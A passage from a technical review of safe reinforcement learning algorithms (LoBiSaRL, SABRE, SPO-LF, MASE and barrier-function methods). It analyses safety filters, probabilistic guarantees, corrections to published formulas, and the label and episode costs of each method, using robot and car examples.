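= f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂T + L₃(x₁ + … + x_t) }

At step t + 1, the conservative action has a deviation of zero. The left side of its test, again with ℓ_Lipschitz, is

f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂(t + 1) + L₃(x₁ + … + x_t) } − L₁L₂(T − t − 1)

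= f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂T + L₃(x₁ + … + x_t) }

The two results are identical. If an action passes at step t with this bound, π♯ passes at step t + 1 with the same remainder. An agent that relies only on ℓ_Lipschitz and can start the episode therefore always has a permitted action. A higher ℓ_GLM can only make an action easier to pass, since the agent uses the larger bound.

ℓ_GLM has no such link between one step and the next. The bound depends on how many labels the agent has for similar pairs, so it can change faster than the true score. For the earlier car with 6,500 labels, half at a spare distance of u = 1 and half at u = 0.8, the half-width of the confidence interval grows from 0.71 at u = 0.8 to 1.12 at u = 0.7. The bound therefore falls by 0.41 even if the estimated score stays the same, but the true score can fall by at most 0.1.

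The same thing can happen to the slow car. At step 20 it takes the middle speed, which passed the test only because of ℓ_GLM. Suppose it has few labels for the next stretch of road, and ℓ_GLM at step 21 is 3.45, 3.60 and 3.40 for the three speeds. The remainders are 2.87, 2.90 and 2.52. ℓ_Lipschitz does no better, because the last deviation reduced its remainder for π♯ to 2.85. All three speeds fail, so A_t is empty and the car cannot follow the instruction to take the nearest action in it. Yet the test at step 20 had shown that π♯ was safe from step 21 on.

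An unsafe label can also empty the set if the agent refits its model during the episode, because the new estimate may be lower everywhere.

### Two repairs

**Carrying the bound forward.** The agent can keep what it knew at the previous step. Let b_t be its lower bound for the action it took at step t. The one-step limit from the previous section gives a bound for every action at the next step, where x_{t+1} is that action's deviation:

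b_t − L₁{ L₂ + (L₃ − 1)x_t + x_{t+1} }

The agent takes the largest of this number, ℓ_GLM and ℓ_Lipschitz. For π♯, where x_{t+1} = 0, subtracting the drift for the remaining steps gives

b_t − L₁{ L₂ + (L₃ − 1)x_t } − L₁L₂(T − t − 1) = b_t − L₁{ L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t }

The right side is the remainder that passed the test at step t, so π♯ passes again. Therefore, if one action passes at the start of an episode, A_t is never empty. ℓ_Lipschitz already works this way because each step subtracts the same one-step limit from its previous value.

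In the example, the bound of 3.95 at step 20 becomes 3.81 for π♯ at step 21, and the remainder is again 3.23. The car can also keep driving at 0.6 m/s for another step, which leaves a remainder of 3.03.

An earlier algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, SPO-LF, uses a related idea. Its agent intersects each state's new confidence interval with the old ones, so the bounds never become looser. In LoBiSaRL, the bound also has to carry over from one state to another. The confidence bounds must therefore all hold at once, across every step, since one false bound would affect all the later ones. If the model's new upper bound for an action falls below the carried lower bound, at least one of them is wrong, and the agent should stop relying on the model.

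**Falling back on π♯.** The agent can also take the conservative action whenever A_t is empty. After the last action that passed the test, it was safe to follow π♯ until the end of the episode, so the agent can keep following π♯ until another action passes. The car would have to slow to 0.2 m/s at step 21. This repair is simpler but allows less deviation, because the agent discards the margin it had at step 20.

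Wendl and colleagues prove that a rule of this form keeps SOOPER within its limit on expected cost. SOOPER's planner treats every switch to the cautious policy as the end of the episode, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that require the cautious policy when it can collect more reward without that policy.

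Neither repair helps if no action passes at the first step, and the agent should then not start the episode.

In the MASE algorithm, which Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, an empty set instead triggers an emergency stop that returns the agent to the initial state. The agent receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop, but the penalty is smaller when the safety estimate is uncertain, because the stop may have been unnecessary. Wendl and colleagues object that such a stop in effect lets the agent halt time in any state, which is impossible for a fast car close to a wall, for example.

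### What caution costs

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn the best safe policy behind a filter that intervenes only when necessary, so filtering need not reduce reward in the long run. They warn that an overly restrictive filter may hurt performance, which may apply to LoBiSaRL because its filter is restrictive.

More labels would improve the estimates of the safety scores, but the filter would subtract the worst-case fall even if the slow car knew every score exactly. To drive at 1.2 m/s at the first step, the car would need a true score of at least 4.28, or a 98.6% probability of a safe label, whereas the threshold of 3 requires only 95.3%. The filter would therefore forbid an action with a score of 4 at that step, even if every possible continuation were safe.

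The filter also limits what the agent can learn, because most of the labels come from actions close to π♯. The best policy may lie outside the set that the agent can initially prove safe, and an agent that only seeks reward inside that set may never enlarge it. In SPO-LF, Wachi and colleagues found that an agent pursuing reward within its known safe region often got stuck in states with little reward, so they added a mode in which the agent explores to learn more about safety when necessary. SOOPER instead adds a reward bonus for visiting states and actions about which its model is uncertain.

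LoBiSaRL gives the agent no incentive to explore, and its penalty on deviation discourages exploration. Designers could add a bonus proportional to ‖φ(s,a)‖_{W⁻¹}, which is large where the agent has few relevant labels. This would not weaken the safety filter, which would still check every action.

Wachi and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much reward LoBiSaRL loses compared with the best safe policy, or on how long it takes to learn. They describe the algorithm as often too conservative in their experiment and name better reward as a goal for future work. SPO-LF is proven to reach a near-optimal policy, but the proof assumes known, deterministic transitions. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's total lost reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode tends to zero. Their proof relies on a learned model of the dynamics, which LoBiSaRL lacks.

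## What the safety guarantee says

Wachi and colleagues do not limit how much reward LoBiSaRL loses, but their Theorem 1 limits how often it acts unsafely. The theorem concerns an agent at step t whose action passes the test

ℓ(s_t, a_t) − F(t, x) ≥ z

and whose later deviations stay within the values x_{t+1}, …, x_T used to calculate F. With a probability of at least 1 − Δ, the agent then satisfies the long-term constraint, so the chance of any unsafe action from step t to the end of the episode is at most δ.

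The preprint's formula for δ is wrong, but the proof supports a corrected version. If the threshold z corresponds to a 99% chance of a safe label, the corrected theorem guarantees only a 60.5% chance that all 50 actions in an episode are safe.

### Two probabilities

The theorem has one probability inside another because the agent can fail in two ways. First, its confidence bound may be wrong, so that its actions are less safe than it calculated, and Δ limits the chance of this. Second, even with a correct bound, an action with a 99% chance of a safe label is unsafe one time in 100, and δ limits the chance of an unsafe label in the rest of the episode.

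Suppose a manufacturer trains 100 cleaning robots separately, with Δ and δ both set to 5%. On average, the bound is wrong for at most five robots, and the theorem does not cover them. They may repeat the same mistake in every episode until new labels correct it. Each of the other robots acts unsafely in at most 5% of its episodes.

If every robot passes the test, the overall chance that an episode is safe is at least (1 − Δ)(1 − δ), or about 90%. A designer who wants 95% could set both Δ and δ to 2.5%.

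Lowering Δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin in LoBiSaRL's model-based bound by 40%, which the agent can offset with about twice as many labels. But more data doesn't make a given action safer, so to lower δ, the agent has to find actions with higher safety scores, which may not exist.

### From the test to the guarantee

The proof starts from the lower confidence bound. With a probability of at least 1 − Δ, the true score of the current action is at least ℓ. (This step inherits the problems with LoBiSaRL's lemma, so it needs one of the newer confidence bounds to be valid.)

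Under the smoothness and movement assumptions, the score then falls by at most F before the episode ends, so all remaining actions have scores of at least z. This step adds no further chance of error, because F allows for every possible next state.

The link function μ is increasing, so an action with a score of at least z gets a safe label with a probability of at least μ(z). Suppose all the labels since step t have been safe. Whatever state the agent has reached, the chance that the next label is also safe is at least μ(z). There are T − t + 1 actions from step t to step T, so multiplying these chances gives

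Pr{ g(s_τ, a_τ) = 1 for every τ from t to T } ≥ μ(z)^(T−t+1)

This bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, and the correct failure probability is δ = 1 − μ(z)^(T−t+1).

The multiplication is valid even if the labels are dependent, as long as each label has a probability of at least μ(z) of being safe given everything that happened before it. Wachi and colleagues assume this condition when they require the label noise to average zero given the past.

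A hidden cause that lasts for several steps, such as a worn brake, can break this assumption. If each action is still safe with a probability of at least μ(z) on average, adding up the risks gives a weaker bound, 1 − (T − t + 1)(1 − μ(z)). For 50 actions at 99% each, the bound is 50% instead of 60.5%. At the much lower risks that a useful guarantee requires, the two bounds are almost equal.

The proof also attaches Δ to the wrong event. Wachi and colleagues write that the test condition holds with probability at least 1 − Δ, and that once it holds, all later scores are certain to reach z. But the agent can calculate whether an action passes the test. The uncertainty is about whether ℓ is correct, and an unsafe action can pass if it isn't.

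Δ limits the chance that a training run produces a wrong bound, but the share of wrong bounds among the agents that pass the test can be larger than Δ. Suppose that only 10% of runs produce an agent that can pass, and that 5% produce a wrong bound. If all the agents with wrong bounds can pass, they make up half of the agents that can.

### The error in the printed formula

The preprint sets

δ = 1 − (1 − μ(z))^(T−t)

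The last step of the proof uses 1 − μ(z) as the minimum chance of a safe label, but in the model that minimum is μ(z), and 1 − μ(z) is the maximum chance of an unsafe label. The exponent is also too small by one because it leaves out one of the remaining actions. Wachi and colleagues repeat the formula on their AAAI 2024 poster and in their slides. Elsewhere in the preprint, they set μ(z) = 1 − δ for a single action, which correctly treats μ(z) as the minimum chance of a safe label.

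At μ(z) = 0.99, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.01⁴⁹, or 10⁻⁹⁸, on the probability that all 50 actions are safe, which is true but too small to be useful. At the last step the exponent is zero, so the lower bound is 1 and the action should be certain to be safe. This is false because the logistic function never reaches 1.

A designer who used the formula to choose the threshold z for a 95% guarantee over 50 actions would get μ(z) ≈ 0.001, or z ≈ −6.9. The agent could then take actions that are unsafe 99.9% of the time. The corrected formula gives z ≈ +6.9.

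### Does the theorem cover Algorithm 1?

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent has already allowed for its later deviations in F. Algorithm 1 instead tests each deviation only when the agent is about to make it, so the theorem does not apply directly.

A similar argument does apply. If all the confidence bounds in an episode are correct, every action that passes its test has a score of at least z. The agent also needs a permitted action at every step, which the published algorithm does not ensure, but either of the repairs described earlier would. If Δ is the chance that any bound in the episode is wrong, the chance of at least one unsafe action is at most

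Δ + 1 − μ(z)^T

In this argument, the current action is safe enough because ℓ is at least z. The possible future fall is subtracted for a different reason, to make sure that π♯ remains available to finish the episode.

### How risk adds up

Small risks per action add up quickly over an episode. The table shows the chance that an entire episode is safe if each action is 99% safe, and how safe each action must be to guarantee a 95% chance of a safe episode.

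| Actions per episode | Chance of a fully safe episode at 99% per action | Safety per action needed for 95% | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.49% | 5.27 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.897% | 6.88 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.949% | 7.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.9949% | 9.88 |

For small δ, the required score is close to log(T/δ), so making an episode ten times longer raises it by only about 2.3. The risk allowed per action, however, is almost inversely proportional to the episode's length.

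The slow car in the earlier examples had a threshold of 3, so each action has at least a 95.3% chance of being safe. Over 50 actions, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the chance of a fully safe episode is at least 8.8%. A designer who set μ(z) to 95%, believing that this covered the whole episode, would get a similar guarantee of 7.7%.

The theorem understates the car's safety because it treats every action as if it scored only z. If the car follows π♯, its score starts at 5 and falls by at most 0.02 per step, so it is still at least 4.02 at the last action. Multiplying the probabilities for the 50 steps gives a 57% chance of a fully safe episode, under the same assumptions. The agent could use this calculation in its test and limit the total risk instead of requiring the same minimum score at every step. But even if the score stayed at 5 throughout, the chance would be only 71%, so the car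 also needs safer actions.

The threshold must not loosen as the episode goes on. Suppose an agent recalculates z at every step so that the remaining actions have a 95% chance of all being safe. The first action must then have a 99.897% chance of being safe, but the last needs only a 95% chance. If the agent takes the maximum permitted risk at every step, the chance of a fully safe episode is 79%, because each new calculation leaves out the risk already taken. Choosing z at the start for all T actions avoids this problem.

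δ applies to each episode separately, so keeping the total risk over 100 episodes of 50 actions each to 5% would require a score of about 11.5.

### The limit on safety scores

LoBiSaRL's assumptions do not allow scores this high unless the model has many features, because they cap every score at √m for m features.

With ten features, the highest possible score is 3.16, which corresponds to a 96% chance of a safe label. Even if every action had that score, the chance of 50 safe actions in a row would be 13%. Raising that chance to the 95% target requires a score of 6.88 for each action, and therefore at least 48 features.

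Adding features makes the confidence bound much wider. With 48 features, the assumptions allow weights that make the slope of the link function, ξ, as small as about 0.00036. At Δ = 5%, the multiplier β in the bound is then about 8,400, compared with 200 for ten features. If the data cover all the features evenly, narrowing the bound to a half-width of 0.5 takes about 14 billion labels, or 270 million episodes of 50 steps. Even that half-width is too wide, because the highest possible score, 6.93, is only 0.05 above the threshold.

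The agent also needs a margin for drift and deviations. If the slow car keeps its starting margin of 2 above the new threshold, the conservative action in the initial state needs a score of 8.88. That score requires at least 79 features and raises β to about 60,000.

The agent could rely on the bound from the first state, which does not use β, but someone would still have to establish the starting score. Showing with 95% confidence that this score is at least 8.88 takes about 22,000 labels for that one action, all of them safe. Showing that it is at least 5 takes about 450.

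Wachi and colleagues say that limiting the lengths of the feature and weight vectors involves no loss of generality. That is true of either limit alone, since a designer can shrink the features and enlarge the weights to match. But together the limits restrict the score and exclude very safe actions from models with few features. The number √m is also arbitrary, since adding 46 nearly useless features to a two-feature model would raise the limit from 1.41 to 6.93 without making any action safer.

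A better assumption would replace √m with a separate limit S on the length of the weight vector. With S = 7, two features can represent a score of 6.88. But β is then about 9,100, because the logistic curve is almost flat at such high scores. A half-width of 0.5 would require about 660 million labels, which is far fewer than with 48 features but still too many to be practical.

A confidence bound that uses the slope at the estimated score would need less data, but even an efficient bound needs many labels for very safe actions. At a score of 7, a textbook 95% interval needs about 17,000 labels of the same action to reach a half-width of 0.5. About 15 of those labels would be unsafe, and an agent that learns only from its own actions would have to cause those unsafe events itself.

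### If "unsafe" is a fixed property

The calculation changes if each state-action pair is permanently safe or unsafe. Suppose a pair is safe exactly when its score is at least z. If the confidence bound is correct, all the remaining scores are at least z, so all the remaining actions are safe. There is no longer any risk to multiply over the steps:

Pr{ every action from t to T is safe } ≥ 1 − Δ

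With Δ = 5%, the guarantee is 95% whether the agent takes 50 actions or 5,000, provided it has enough margin to cover the possible fall in the score. The length of the episode affects the guarantee only through F.

The threshold can also be much lower. Suppose an action by the cleaning robot counts as safe if at least half of all reviewers would call it safe. The threshold is then z = 0, and a model with two features can represent scores above and below it. At Δ = 5%, β is about 40 instead of 8,400.

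Under this interpretation, the labels must still be random, because the logistic model does not fit error-free labels. Each label must therefore be an imperfect judgement of a fixed fact, and reviewers must disagree more often about pairs near the boundary.

The designers must also choose the right boundary. Suppose every action that fewer than 75% of reviewers call safe causes harm, but the designers set the threshold at 50%. An action that 60% of reviewers call safe would then count as safe and cause harm every time the robot took it. A slightly low threshold would raise the risk only slightly if harm were random, but with a fixed boundary the agent will always treat some harmful actions as safe.

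### What each premise contributes

The following table applies to the corrected theorem with random labels.

| Premise | What it secures | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a safe label is μ applied to a weighted sum of known features | The agent can estimate the safety of actions it has not tried | More labels can make the agent more confident in a wrong score |
| The confidence bounds are all correct with a probability of at least 1 − Δ | The agent rarely overestimates the safety of an action | Unsafe actions can pass the test more often than Δ allows |
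| A valid lower limit on the conservative action's score in the initial state | The agent can act before it has enough labels | The agent cannot start, or starts without a guarantee |
| Similar state-action pairs have similar features | A small movement causes only a small fall in the score | The next action may be unsafe even if the state barely changes |
| The limit on movement covers every possible next state | F is valid although the agent does not know the transitions | One unusually large movement can take the score below z |
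| Later deviations stay within F, or each action passes its own test and π♯ is the fallback | All later actions have scores of at least z | A safe action can lead to unsafe ones |
| Each label follows the model given everything that happened before | The chances of a safe label multiply over the remaining steps | Adding up the average risks gives a weaker guarantee, if those averages are still valid |
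| The model allows scores above the z needed for the chosen δ | The designers can ask for a useful level of safety | No action passes, or the designers must accept a higher risk |
| The labels record harm correctly | A guarantee about labels is also a guarantee about harm | The agent can cause harm that the labels never show |

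## Methods that start from other assumptions

LoBiSaRL needs an upper bound on how far each action can move the state and a lower bound on the safety of its first conservative action. Many designers cannot supply these numbers but know other facts about their system. For example, a cleaning robot can usually stop where it is, a warehouse vehicle may move exactly as commanded, and a robot that learns in a simulator can crash without damage. Other methods rely on such facts, and their guarantees depend on which facts they assume.

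### A safe fallback and a reliable labeller

SABRE, the algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, assumes access to a policy π_safe that always takes safe actions and to a labeller who answers questions between episodes without error. It assumes nothing about how far an action can move the state. It replaces the logistic model with a class F of candidate safety functions, each of which classifies every state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and assumes that F contains the true function.

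The class must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of pairs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For example, thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1 because a threshold can label any single state safe or unsafe, but it cannot label the lower of two states unsafe and the higher one safe. Without such a restriction, a learner could not use the labels of some pairs to predict the labels of others.

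SABRE keeps the functions in F that fit every label so far. It treats a policy as provably safe if all of these functions classify each of its actions as safe, or if the policy is π_safe itself.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts on a landing and can either stay put, which is always safe, or move forward one tile. The stairs begin at an unknown tile. In the first episode the robot can only stay, but afterwards it asks whether moving forward from the first tile is safe. If so, in the next episode it can drive to the second tile and stop there, then ask afterwards whether moving forward from that tile is safe. The robot learns whether each move is safe before making it, whereas LoBiSaRL's agent has to act to get a label.

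### SABRE's two loops

SABRE extends this procedure to worlds with random transitions and many possible states. At the start of each round of the outer loop, the agent works out which policies are provably safe and keeps this set fixed for the round. It then repeats an inner loop:

1. The agent sets aside the task's reward and uses an exploration reward instead, which is 1 in every state where the remaining functions disagree about some action and 0 elsewhere.
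2. A standard learning algorithm searches the fixed set for a policy that collects nearly as much of this reward as possible.
3. The agent follows that policy for a batch of episodes and records the states it visits.
4. The labeller classifies every action in those states about which the remaining functions disagree.

After the last round, the agent returns to the task's reward and looks for the best provably safe policy.

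The outer loop runs H times, where H is the number of steps per episode. All policies start from the same distribution of initial states, so after one round the agent can tell in almost every case which actions are safe at the first step. It can then explore the states those safe actions lead to, and the next round teaches it almost as much about the second step. After H rounds, little remains unknown about safety in any state that a safe policy is likely to visit. Bennett and colleagues need the two loops for their proof and suggest that a better analysis might need only one.

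The exploration reward matters because an agent that pursues only the task's reward may learn about safety very slowly. Bennett and colleagues consider such an agent, which switches to π_safe and asks for labels whenever it happens to reach an uncertain state. They could not easily bound how fast its uncertainty would shrink or how many labels it would need.

The inner-loop search must also be safe, but standard learning algorithms try actions freely. SABRE can place a layer between the learner and the environment to replace any action not yet proven safe with the action of π_safe. This layer plays the same role as LoBiSaRL's filter.

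### Why SABRE takes no unsafe action

If the labels are correct, the true safety function fits all of them, so it is never eliminated. Any action that all the remaining functions classify as safe is therefore safe under the true function. This holds with certainty for any episode length and any number of labels. With fewer labels, the agent uses π_safe more often.

The guarantee fails if the true function is missing from F, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Label errors are also hard for SABRE to detect, because the agent asks only about pairs on which the remaining functions disagree. If it asks one question at a time, some remaining function fits either answer, so a wrong answer never produces a contradiction and the agent has no reason to ask about that pair again.

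The comparison table by Wachi and colleagues lists SABRE's safety function as a generalised linear model, which is misleading. SABRE's experiment uses functions that classify a state-action pair by the sign of a weighted sum of features. These resemble LoBiSaRL's safety score with a sharp cut-off, but they have no link function and do not allow random labels. An action that is labelled safe 95% of the time fits LoBiSaRL's model but not SABRE's.

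Wachi and colleagues also object that no policy could save their Formula 1 car once it is one metre from the wall. Whether this objection holds depends on what the labels mean. Suppose the labeller calls an action unsafe if it could take the car to a point where braking no longer prevents a crash. An agent that takes only safe actions then never reaches such a point, and full braking can serve as π_safe. SABRE's safety argument uses π_safe only in states the agent reaches, so it does not require π_safe to save the car one metre from the wall.

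Labels from a crash sensor would not work because they come too late. SABRE therefore relies on the labeller to judge long-term safety, so the labeller must know how the car brakes even if the agent does not.

### How many labels and episodes SABRE needs

Let ε be the accepted shortfall in total reward compared with the best safe policy, and A the number of actions. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE reaches this target with high probability using a number of labels proportional to

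A·H²·log(1/ε)

and a number of episodes that grows at least in proportion to

H⁴/ε

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound on labels by four and the bound on episodes by at least 16. SABRE saves the labeller's time by using more of the agent's, which makes sense if a person labels and a robot drives.

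Both bounds also grow with the VC dimension, the number of policies the agent needs to cover every state that safe policies visit, and the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient measures how large the region of disagreement is relative to how far the remaining functions are from the true one. For a threshold on a line with evenly spread states, the coefficient is 2, because thresholds within a distance r of the true one can disagree about states in an interval of length 2r.

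The learning algorithm inside SABRE requires additional episodes. For an environment with S separate states and no other structure, Bennett and colleagues use a standard algorithm that brings the total to the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε² episodes. Doubling the episode length H multiplies this bound by 256.

The experiment with SABRE used a small simulated world with four actions and five steps per episode. The agent could learn about safety faster on a path with low rewards than on one with high rewards. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm used within SABRE, reached a similar reward on its own but took many unsafe actions. The labeller classified only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs that SABRE encountered, which is about 70 labels if the percentage refers to the 35,000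 actions of one run.

The perfect safety record follows from the design, since the labels were correct and the safety class suited the task. The reward and the small number of labels are more informative because the theorem does not explain them. PPO lacks the performance guarantee that the theorem requires of the inner learner, and the test used far fewer episodes than the proof requires. With H = 5, ε = 0.1, a 5% chance of missing the target and a disagreement coefficient of 1, the proof's constants give more than ten million episodes per pass through the inner loop. SABRE can evidently do much better than its bounds in a small environment, but one test with five-step episodes is weak evidence about longer tasks.

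### Emergency stops and calls for help

Bennett and colleagues suggest that the fallback, π_safe, could end the episode early or let an expert take control instead of taking an ordinary action.

MASE, the emergency-stop algorithm described earlier, relies on the first option. Unlike SABRE, it needs numerical safety feedback, according to Wachi and colleagues. An emergency stop suits a robot that someone can pick up and carry back to its starting point. A car at 100 km/h needs another 77 m to stop, so an agent that uses braking as its emergency stop has to start braking while it still has that much room.

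If an expert needs one second to react before taking over, the car travels another 28 m, so the agent must ask for help at least 105 m from the wall. The expert must also be able to handle every state in which the agent might ask. Asking for help therefore assumes a known safe policy, as an emergency stop does.

SABRE's analysis bounds how often a trained agent would need this help. By the end of training, with high probability, the chance that a safe policy enters the region of disagreement during an episode is at most ε/(2H). For ε = 0.1 and H = 50 steps, that is at most one episode in 1,000. During exploration, the agent seeks out uncertain states, so it may need help in almost every episode.

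Some methods instead have a person watch every action and step in when necessary. The agent then does not have to recognise when it needs help, but the person has to stay alert throughout training. SABRE avoids this burden because it collects labels only between episodes.

### When the agent knows where its actions lead

SPO-LF, the earlier algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the agent knows which, so the agent can check a route before taking it. SPO-LF also needs a set of initial states known to be safe, although the comparison table in the LoBiSaRL paper lists no additional assumption for it.

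In SPO-LF, each state has a safety value between 0 and 1, which must be at least a threshold h. The agent receives a noisy measurement of this value in the state it occupies, and its sensors show the features of nearby states. It can therefore estimate the safety of a state before entering it, even if safety changes abruptly from one state to the next, as it does when a pedestrian stands in the road. LoBiSaRL's assumption of smooth features excludes such abrupt changes.

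SPO-LF adds a state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

- **Safety.** The lower confidence bound on the state's safety value is at least h.
- **Reachability.** The agent can get there from the states already in the set.
- **Return.** The agent can get back to the set through states that pass the safety test.

Suppose a cleaning robot in a living room can see a study and a conservatory, both with clear floors. It rules out the study because the only way there crosses a tangle of electrical cords. It also rules out the conservatory because it could drop down the small step into it but could not climb back up. The conservatory may be harmless, but the robot has seen only part of it and could end up somewhere with no safe move.

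The return test gives SPO-LF long-term safety without a conservative policy. Because the agent knows the outcome of every move, it also does not have to subtract anything for drift. However, SPO-LF rules out harmless moves that the agent cannot undo, so it would be a poor choice for a delivery robot that cannot take back a parcel.

If every next state passes the tests and the confidence bounds are valid, the safety value stays at or above h at all times with high probability. Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 25-by-25 grid, where it took no unsafe actions. An agent that ignored safety took 3.4 on average, and one that moved at random took 49. In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions in 200 runs. It earned about as much reward as three established deep-learning methods, all of which took unsafe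 actions.

Only the grid experiment avoids the problem with the confidence bound described earlier. The grid's link function is linear, so the condition on the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix disappears. The robot's link function is logistic, and the agent started with 40 samples. With binary labels, the condition would require an eigenvalue above 300 even for a single feature, and 40 samples cannot raise it above 40. The robot's results are good evidence that the method works on that task, but they do not show that the guarantee would hold there with binary labels.

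Wachi and colleagues consider it fairly easy to extend SPO-LF to transitions that are unknown but deterministic. Random transitions are a bigger obstacle because a move can end in several places, and the agent may know a way back from only some of them.

In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are not fully known, but they are linear in known features, so experience in one state helps the agent predict what will happen in others. According to the comparison in the LoBiSaRL paper, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) developed a safe algorithm for linear MDPs with random transitions. The algorithm requires numerical feedback, a linear safety function and a known safe policy, so it suits a designer who has a safe fallback and a sensor that measures the safety margin.

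### Accepting damage while learning

An agent can learn to be safe without a fallback, a model of the transitions or smooth features if its designers accept some damage. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study how much exposure to unsafe actions this takes. After each action, their agent receives a signal of 1 for damage and 0 otherwise.

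The analysis begins with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull. Each pull of arm a causes damage with probability μ_a. In the strict version, an arm is unsafe if μ_a > 0, and the agent permanently drops an arm the first time it causes damage. Safe arms never cause damage, so the agent never drops one.

An unsafe arm causes its first damage after 1/μ_a pulls on average. The expected number of times the agent pulls unsafe arms, which Castellano and colleagues call exposure, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ_a over those arms. For three arms with damage rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5, the limit is

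10 + 20 + 2 = 32 pulls

Only three of these pulls cause damage, one for each arm. An arm that causes damage once in a million pulls would add a million pulls to the limit but only one damaging event. If each event destroys a robot, the designers need to budget for one robot per unsafe arm, however rare the damage is.

Castellano and colleagues also bound the time needed to find all the unsafe arms. With ten arms, three of them unsafe as above, an agent that chooses evenly among the remaining arms needs at most 254 pulls on average. But the agent cannot tell when it has finished unless it knows a lower limit on the damage rates.

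Labelling errors have almost the opposite effect here from the one they have on SABRE. If the sensor misses 20% of damaging events, the agent still finds every unsafe arm, and the limit on exposure rises only from 32 to 40 pulls. But a single false alarm makes the agent drop a safe arm permanently. If false alarms keep occurring on every arm, the agent eventually runs out of arms.

### Tolerating a low damage rate

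Few real actions have a damage rate of exactly zero. In a relaxed version of the problem, the designers choose a tolerated damage rate μ and a lower rate μ₀. The agent keeps a running total for each arm, adding log(μ/μ₀) after each damaging pull and subtracting log((1 − μ₀)/(1 − μ)) after each harmless one. It drops the arm when the total reaches log(1/α), where α is an upper bound on the chance of dropping an arm whose damage rate is μ₀ or less. The agent may keep or drop arms with rates between μ₀ and μ.

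For μ = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.05 and α = 5%, each damaging event adds 0.69 and each harmless pull subtracts 0.054. The total has to reach 3.0. According to Castellano and colleagues, the agent needs at most

1 + log(1/α)/K pulls

on average to drop an unsafe arm, where K = μ log(μ/μ₀) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ₀)) is the average gain per pull at a damage rate of μ. In the example, this is 146 pulls.

However, this bound is too low. The proof treats the last pull as an average one, although the total can cross the limit only when a pull causes damage. Allowing for this gives a bound of

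(log(1/α) + log(μ/μ₀))/K

or 179 pulls in the example. The error is easiest to see when μ₀ is close to zero. The test then turns into the strict rule, which takes 1/μ_a pulls on average, but the printed bound falls to a single pull. The corrected bound falls to 1/μ, as it should.

When the agent tolerates some damage, an arm with a damage rate just above 0.1 may cause about 18 damaging events before the agent drops it, compared with one event under the strict rule.

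### Tracing damage back to its cause

In an MDP, damage may occur several steps after the mistake that caused it. Castellano and colleagues handle this delay with a barrier function B(s,a), whose true value is 0 if some policy can avoid all future damage after action a in state s, and −∞ if no policy can. Unlike the control barrier functions described earlier, B does not require engineers to design it by hand.

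The agent sets every value to 0 at first. After each transition from s to s′ with damage signal d, it updates

B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′,a′)

Damage makes the middle term log 0 = −∞, which permanently marks the pair as unsafe. The pair is also permanently marked if the agent has already marked every action in the next state, because the last term is then −∞.

In the earlier example, the car fails to brake 77 m from the wall. After the first crash, the agent marks only the last action before impact. After further crashes, it has marked every action in the last state before impact, including braking. It then marks the actions that lead to that state, and the marks spread backwards until they reach states where full braking still prevents a crash. The agent thus needs neither a model of the car nor a labeller who understands stopping distances to learn where it has to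 brake.

The number of transitions this takes depends on the lag L, the longest time an unavoidable crash can take to happen, measured in steps. It would be about 56 for this car. For |S| states and |A| actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent finds every unsafe pair after an average of at most

(L + 1)·(|S||A|/ρ)·log(|S||A| + 1)

samples, where ρ is the lowest non-zero transition probability. With 100 states, four actions, ρ = 0.1 and a lag of 5, the limit is about 144,000. (The damage probabilities must also be at least ρ when they are not zero. The theorem does not state this, but its proof needs it.)

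The agent needs far fewer samples than it would to find an optimal policy, because it rules out an action after observing one path to damage and does not have to estimate how likely damage is. This also makes the method too strict for many physical systems. For example, even a tiny risk of brake failure would eventually rule out every action.

Castellano and colleagues also allow up to a fixed number of damaging events per episode. The number remaining is added to the agent's state, and only exceeding the limit then counts as damage. This suits a robot that can survive a few bumps, but it does not help with rare brake failures, because no policy can guarantee staying within the limit.

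The theorem also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on demand. A simulator allows this, but a real car would have to drive to each state first, and it could not return to the road after a crash without help.

In their experiment, a simulated robot moved at a constant speed through a 5 m by 5 m room with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing positions, headings and actions into discrete values gave 28,224 state-action pairs. The agent first learned the barrier function over two million episodes from random starting points. It then learned to reach a goal by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward of each action, while avoiding every action it had marked as unsafe.

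In 100 test runs at each of several stages of training, the agent with the barrier always reached the goal. Q-learning without the barrier reached it in 49 of 100 runs, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The agent with the barrier also stayed further from the obstacle. This may be partly because the room is divided into coarse cells, and damage from an action at one position rules out that action for every position in the same cell.

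Learning the barrier took 40 times as many episodes as the longer period of ordinary Q-learning, so the comparison does not show that the barrier saves experience overall. But the barrier does not depend on the reward, so the agent could reuse it for other goals in the same room. The extra training is easier to justify if the robot has many tasks and can learn the barrier in simulation.

### Choosing a method

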